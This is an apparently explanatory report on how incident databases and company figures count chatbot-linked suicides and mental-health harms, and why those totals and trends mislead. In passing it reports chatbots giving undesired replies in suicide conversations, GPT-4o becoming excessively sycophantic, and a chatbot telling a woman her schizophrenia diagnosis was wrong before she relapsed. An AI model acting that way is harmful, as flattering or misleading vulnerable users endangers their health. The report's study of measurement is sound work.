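| News article | That someone has publicly made a claim | Whether the claim is true | AIID, AIM and Wikipedia's list; the MIT tracker through AIID |
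| Court complaint | What the plaintiffs allege | The defendant's evidence | AIID and Kookmin Ilbo; AIM only through news coverage |
| Company statement | What the company admits or disputes | What its internal records show | AIID; AIM only through news coverage |
| Chat log | What the user and the chatbot wrote, and when | How the replies affected the user | The Human Line Project; AIID and AIM through published excerpts |
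| Account by a user or relative | What that person experienced or saw | The diagnosis and the cause | The Human Line Project; AIID and AIM when the account is published |
| Medical records | Diagnoses, earlier illness and treatment | Chatbot use that nobody recorded | The Vanderbilt and Danish studies; no public tracker directly |
| Coroner's or medical examiner's finding | The medical cause of death and often the person's intent | Usually, why the person died by suicide | AIID if someone submits it; AIM only through news coverage |
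| Court ruling on the facts | Whether the evidence met the legal standard | What happened in cases that settled | AIID if someone submits it; AIM through news coverage, with direct use planned |

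## What the counts can and cannot support

Even if a court had confirmed every chatbot-linked harm in AIID and AIM, the number of cases wouldn't show how dangerous chatbots are. That number also depends on how many people used them and how many of the harms reached a database:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded

Exposure is the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. In this invented example, the count triples although the risk to each user falls by a quarter:

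| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| People harmed per million users | 10 | 7.5 |
| People harmed | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of being recorded | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 5 | 15 |

The number of users doubled, and so did the chance that a harm would be recorded, perhaps because a famous lawsuit led more families to search old laptops. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that chatbots had become three times as dangerous.

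AIM needs a further factor, the number of entries per recorded case. Duplicates raise it and composites lower it.

### An estimate for US users

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm per exposure, using the same question as in their database search. They call it a monitoring question because it specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and the period covered. Exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations with a bad reply, so a conversation can count as a harm even if the user was never injured.

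No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several partial ones:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 per cent were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT received between 60 and 75 per cent of web traffic to the main chatbots. Scaling up to include its rivals gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
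3. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every week gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI also published ratings of its models' replies in difficult conversations about suicide. Applying these to all chatbots gave about 2.4 million conversations with undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

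| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with undesired replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Mengesha and colleagues print the last calculation as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 3 divided by 1.7 is about 1.8. They meant 1.7 divided by 3, so the mistake doesn't affect their conclusion.

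They label the result "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling. Their other labels are "Escalating" (both rising), "Receding" (both falling) and "Concentrating" (exposure falling, harm per exposure rising). They estimate that the number of bad replies rose by two-thirds, although "Mitigating" sounds reassuring.

The "Mitigating" label has a weight of 58.6 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values within those margins and classified each draw. When the calculation is repeated from their published figures, harm per exposure falls in about 82 per cent of draws and rises in about 14 per cent. Their method subtracts the second share from the first and treats only the remainder, a little under 70 per cent, as classifiable.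 It divides this remainder between "Mitigating" (58.6 per cent) and "Escalating" (9.8 per cent), and labels the other 31.6 per cent "Unclassifiable".

The 58.6 per cent is therefore a deliberately cautious weight, not the probability that chatbots became safer. It also depends on margins of error that Mengesha and colleagues say are rough estimates.

### Why the fall depends on OpenAI's ratings

The user numbers and the 0.15 per cent estimate have almost no effect on the fall from 60 to 33 per cent. They scale the number of relevant conversations and the number of bad replies equally, so they cancel when the bad replies are divided by the conversations. If OpenAI had estimated 0.3 per cent instead, both totals would double and the rates would stay the same.

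What remains is the share of undesired replies, which Mengesha and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's ratings. They used 60 per cent for the whole of 2024, so the 2024 rate is simply the number they started with. The 2025 rate is an average of three numbers. The shares of conversations in this table are approximate and assume steady growth during the year:

| Months of 2025 | Share of the year's relevant conversations | Undesired replies |
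|---|---|---|
| January to July | 44% | 60% |
| August and September | 20% | 20% |
| October to December | 36% | 8% |
| Whole year | 100% | 33% |

The estimate assumes no change through July 2025, so all of the improvement comes after that, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Sophie Rottenberg, Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin all died in the first seven months of 2025, so "Mitigating" doesn't describe the period when the best-known deaths occurred.

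The constant 60 per cent is also partly a guess, because OpenAI published no comparable ratings for the models before GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The estimate does not allow for this. If replies got worse that spring and then improved, a comparison of yearly totals would not show the change.

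OpenAI's ratings were a poor fit for this purpose in other ways. The company tested its models on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The share of bad replies in ordinary conversations was probably well below 60 per cent, which would make the totals of 2.4 and 4 million too high. OpenAI also counts a reply as "undesired" if it doesn't fully comply with the company's guidelines, which is a broader category than replies that encourage suicide or fail to discourage it.

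The size of the improvement depends on who did the rating. OpenAI's automated test found that 91 per cent of the updated GPT-5's replies complied with its guidelines, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If GPT-4o's rate of undesired answers was 60 per cent, that reduction would leave 29 per cent rather than 8. Using 29 per cent from August onwards would put the 2025 rate at about 43 per cent, which would still be an improvement, but a much smaller one.

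Incident data had no practical effect on the label. Mengesha and colleagues use a database's total as the minimum for their harm estimate. The low end of their margin of error for 2025 is 2 million bad replies, about 200 times the 10,014 harms at the low end of AIID's range. AIID's increase also doesn't independently support the estimate, because one of the composite entries contributing to that increase is based on OpenAI's figures for suicidal users.

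### How far to trust the 4 and 12 million

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 243 million people in the US used chatbots every week by the end of 2025, which seems too high. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults and 64 per cent of teenagers used chatbots. Half of all adults is about 130 million people, and teenagers would add perhaps 14 million. The most likely explanation is that Mengesha and colleagues' scaling counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice.

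They also acknowledge that one long conversation can be counted in several weeks. Someone who confided in ChatGPT every week for a year would add 52 to the total. The 12 million is therefore closer to a count of weeks in which users sought help than to a count of people.

OpenAI calls the 0.15 per cent figure an initial estimate that could change materially, and explains that finding enough of the real cases means tolerating some false alarms. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 users really discussed suicidal plans, and the software detected 80 of them but wrongly flagged 70 other users, it would report 150 users, or 0.15 per cent. Nearly half of those would be false alarms.

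Mengesha and colleagues applied this one figure, published in October 2025, to both years and to every chatbot. The threefold rise in exposure they estimate therefore comes from growth in the number of users, and is not evidence that a larger share of users were suicidal. The estimate also cannot separate teenagers from adults, or general assistants from companion apps.

### When a total is a lower bound

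Mengesha and colleagues call database totals a "hard lower bound" because true harm can't be less than what a database has already recorded. This is correct only if the recorded cases are real, distinct and correctly attributed to a chatbot. They must also fit the question and the period. AIM has entries that fail each of these conditions:

- **Distinct events:** AIM has at least four entries that cover Adam Raine's death.
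- **A real event:** The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is about a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. This is probably the Aarhus study, which found 38 patients whom chatbots seemed to have harmed. Software that estimates the number of harms from the summary could easily choose 54,000.
- **Correct attribution:** In the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), a generated explanation treats OpenAI's usage data as showing a "direct or indirect causal link" with harm. The data show what users wrote, not why they were in distress.
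- **The right period:** The OECD dated an entry on a 14-year-old Character.AI user to March 2026, although he seems to be the Florida boy who died in 2024. His death belongs in an all-time total but not in the total for 2026.

AIID's range of 10,014 to 110,025 harms for 2025 is also unreliable, and even 10,014 is not a lower bound, because almost all of the range comes from the three composites. OpenAI's estimate counts users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, but the question was about chatbots' replies. The composite on harmful chatbot characters counts characters rather than harmful conversations.

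Without the composites and the three safety tests, six individual cases remain. Six is a lower bound for chatbot-linked cases, because someone has publicly connected each person's crisis to a chatbot. It would be a lower bound for cases with harmful replies only if each had a genuine chat log showing one, and for cases of harm caused by chatbots only if each also had evidence of causation.

A single entry can also cover many cases. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers "dozens of cases" that medical professionals reported. Counting it as one case might miss most of them, but adding dozens to the total could count some twice, because they may already have their own entries.

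Mengesha and colleagues also make the weaker claim that even a database with duplicates probably undercounts AI harms, because so many go unreported. That is very likely true of bad replies, since AIM had only 77 matching entries for 2025 and chatbots hold an enormous number of conversations. It is less certain for deaths that chatbots caused, because some of the people in the databases might have died anyway. In either case, the claim rests on a judgement that missing cases outnumber false ones, so the count is not a guaranteed minimum.

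### A model from public health

Disease agencies also work with incomplete reports. They learn of some infections late, test more people in some months than others and receive more reports when a disease is in the news. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapted the agencies' methods to AIID. Their model makes three adjustments:

1. It estimates how long incidents take to reach the database and adds an allowance for recent ones that haven't arrived yet.
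2. It divides the number of incidents by a measure of exposure.
3. It uses Google search data to estimate how much of a rise comes from public attention, then removes that part.

The model then assigns each month to one of six phases, from "No Evidenced Occurrence" through "Rapid Expansion" to "Rare and Mitigated". Two of the phases cover "endemic" harms, which continue at a steady level.

Abraham and colleagues mention that the model could be used to study suicide-related harms from mental-health chatbots, but they demonstrated it only on self-driving cars and deepfakes. The car study is the more informative test because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, so the researchers could compare 75 AIID incidents with official records.

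Between 2019 and early 2025, AIID's monthly incident counts matched official collision counts very poorly. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for late reporting, didn't raise the correlation much. When the researchers classified each month from AIID and then from the official data, the two classifications agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (kappa = 0.06).

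Part of the mismatch arises because companies must report minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and because AIID never had more than four incidents in a month. But Abraham and colleagues conclude that such models are inadequate on their own, and that experts should decide the phase using the data as one input. They reach this conclusion even though one of them, Sean McGregor, co-wrote AIID's editorial guide.

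The deepfake study used 296 incidents and had no official count for comparison. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The finding held when they varied the model's settings, but it could still be wrong, because every version assumes that GitHub popularity is a good measure of how many people make deepfakes.

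Applying the model to chatbot-linked suicides would be harder still:

- Exposure would have to come mainly from the companies, since nobody else can count the conversations.
- The delay varies with a family's decisions, and a relative might find someone's messages years later or never.
- The adjustment for attention could remove a real increase. If more deaths lead more people to search for news about chatbots and suicide, the model could mistake the extra deaths for an effect of publicity.

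Mandatory reporting makes a large difference. Mengesha and colleagues also applied their method to self-driving cars. They had to estimate the miles driven, but regulators had counted the crashes, with 537 official reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Raw crashes nearly doubled, as did the number of bad chatbot replies, but the weight for "Mitigating" was 91 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for chatbots.

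### Why overlap doesn't reveal the missing cases

Researchers sometimes estimate an unknown total from two incomplete lists. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks some of the fish in a lake, releases them, catches a second group and counts the marked ones. If few are marked, the lake probably holds many more fish. The formula is:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

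It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails for AIID and AIM because both depend on news coverage.

Suppose that 1,000 people have a chatbot-linked crisis and newspapers cover 100 of them. One database records 60 of those, the other records 50, and 30 are in both. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 30, or 100, which correctly estimates the number of cases in the news but leaves out the other 900.

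Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If researchers recognised only 15 of the 30 shared cases, perhaps because AIM's summaries leave out many names, the formula would give 200. The extra 100 could be mistaken for undiscovered cases, though they would result only from poor matching.

Adding another public tracker wouldn't help much. The MIT tracker copies its incidents from AIID, so it adds no new ones. The AIAAIC Repository has its own entries, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that AIAAIC and AIID collect incidents in similar ways. Anyone can submit a case to either database, and both review submissions before publishing them.

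A list from hospitals or from people reporting their own experiences would be more useful because it wouldn't depend on newspapers. But researchers would have to recognise the same person on both lists, and the Human Line Project removed names before sharing its accounts with Morrin and colleagues.

### The totals side by side

Even without the problem of missing cases, the published totals count different things:

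| Source | Total | What gets counted |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, all AI harms | 1,460 incidents in 2026 | Alleged harm or near harm that a source documents |
| AIM, all AI harms | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 | News events that software labels as actual or plausible harm |
| AIAAIC, all topics | 905 entries in May 2024 | Incidents and controversies involving AI |
| AIID, self-harm search | 12 entries for 2025, six of them individual cases | Entries in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it |
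| AIM, self-harm search | 77 entries for 2025, or three individual cases after cleaning | The same, among entries AIM places in the United States |
| Hudon's news study | 36 cases in 71 articles | Specific cases in English- or French-language news |
| Kookmin Ilbo | 22 cases since 2023 | Deaths and other serious harms that its reporters found worldwide |
| Morrin and colleagues | 185 accounts, including four suicides | Harm that users or people close to them reported through an online form |
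| Vanderbilt study | 28 of 215,712 patients | Psychosis that researchers linked to chatbot use from medical records |
| Danish study | 38 of about 54,000 patients | Chatbot use that seemed to have harmed a psychiatric patient |
| OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, however ChatGPT replied |

Adding these totals would count some people, including Adam Raine, several times.

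Comparing the rows can also mislead. The Danish share of patients, about 7 in 10,000, is more than five times the Vanderbilt share of 1.3 in 10,000. But the Danish researchers looked for several kinds of harm and the Vanderbilt researchers only for psychosis, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous in Denmark. Neither share is a rate among chatbot users, because both teams divided by all psychiatric patients, whether or not those patients used a chatbot.

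Equal percentages can also measure different things. The Danish figure of 0.07 per cent is the share of psychiatric patients whom chatbots seemed to have harmed. OpenAI's estimate, also 0.07 per cent, is the share of weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause.

### Five uses of a count

The databases are most reliable for showing that a kind of case exists, because one well-documented case is enough. Sophie Rottenberg's messages show that someone can discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot for months without anyone else knowing. Ten more entries about her would add no further evidence of this, but a second person's chat log would. A harm with no entries may have occurred without being reported, which is why Abraham and colleagues named their first phase "No Evidenced Occurrence".

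Cases can also suggest how a chatbot might cause harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues list one in which an AI told a woman with well-managed schizophrenia that her diagnosis was wrong, and she relapsed. In the Human Line accounts that mention a duration, the person had typically used the chatbot for a year. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people may come to rely on a chatbot more over time, and that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations.

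These ideas are reasonable to test, and the second is easy to test because researchers can run long conversations themselves. But incident data alone can't confirm a mechanism. Everyone in the Human Line accounts had reportedly come to harm, so we can't tell whether a habit common among them is just as common among people who used a chatbot as heavily and stayed well.

Counts are a poor basis for ranking products. ChatGPT appears in 68 per cent of the Human Line accounts and Character.AI in 8 per cent, which Morrin and colleagues say may reflect market share. Dividing by users reverses the order:

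| | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 126 | 15 |
| Users in 2025 | About 850 million a week | 45 million a month |
| Accounts per million users | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Monthly users outnumber weekly ones, so using the same period for both would widen the gap. But the second ranking isn't reliable either. ChatGPT outnumbers Character.AI by about four to one in users' own accounts, and by more than 35 to one in accounts from relatives and others. The form for relatives and others also listed ChatGPT, Character.AI, Replika and JanitorAI as choices, but people had to type in Claude, Gemini or Grok, so they may have been more likely to report the listed products.

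The databases have similar biases. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that they over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. It also finds that OpenAI is linked to more incidents of all kinds than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. A company with many users and a famous name would rank high even if its product were no more dangerous than others.

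A database can track a trend only if its chance of recording each case stays about the same. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because steady biases cancel. If a database always caught 5 per cent of cases, its count would double whenever the true number doubled. But for chatbot-linked harms, the chance of being recorded has probably changed a lot since August 2025, as lawsuits brought publicity and AIID changed its rules.

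AIID's total goes up even if each year is safer than the last, because old incidents stay in the database. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports 657 incidents in May 2024 and 759 that September. The database had 1,200 by October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 in 2026.

The dates in Morrin and colleagues look more promising, since they show when the harm began rather than when someone reported it. Most of the 86 dated cases began between April and September 2025, soon after the GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across ChatGPT conversations. This peak could reflect a real rise in harm, but the timing of the online form might have produced a similar one even if the risk had been constant. The form opened in August 2025, when those months were fresh in people's minds, and closed in February 2026,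 before many later cases would have come to light.

People may also treat a database's claims about trends as stronger evidence than they are. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". People could likewise mistake a blog post about a rise in chatbot-linked suicides for a study.

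Incident counts are least suited to estimating prevalence, or how common a harm is among users, because they give neither the number of people harmed nor the number who could have been. OpenAI's percentages do have a known denominator, and NPR calculates that 0.15 per cent of 900 million weekly users is over 1.35 million people. But this figure measures how many people express suicidal plans to ChatGPT, not how many ChatGPT harms, and some who express such plans may be safer for doing so.

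A count of suicides among users wouldn't show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the suicide rate. Suppose that people who use ChatGPT would die by suicide at a rate of 5 per 100,000 a year without it. Among 900 million users, that is 45,000 deaths a year. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1 per cent, there would be 450 more or fewer deaths a year. A database could hold several hundred genuine suicides by ChatGPT users in either case. To find out which effect ChatGPT had, researchers would have to follow users and similar people who don't use chatbots over time, and compare the two groups.
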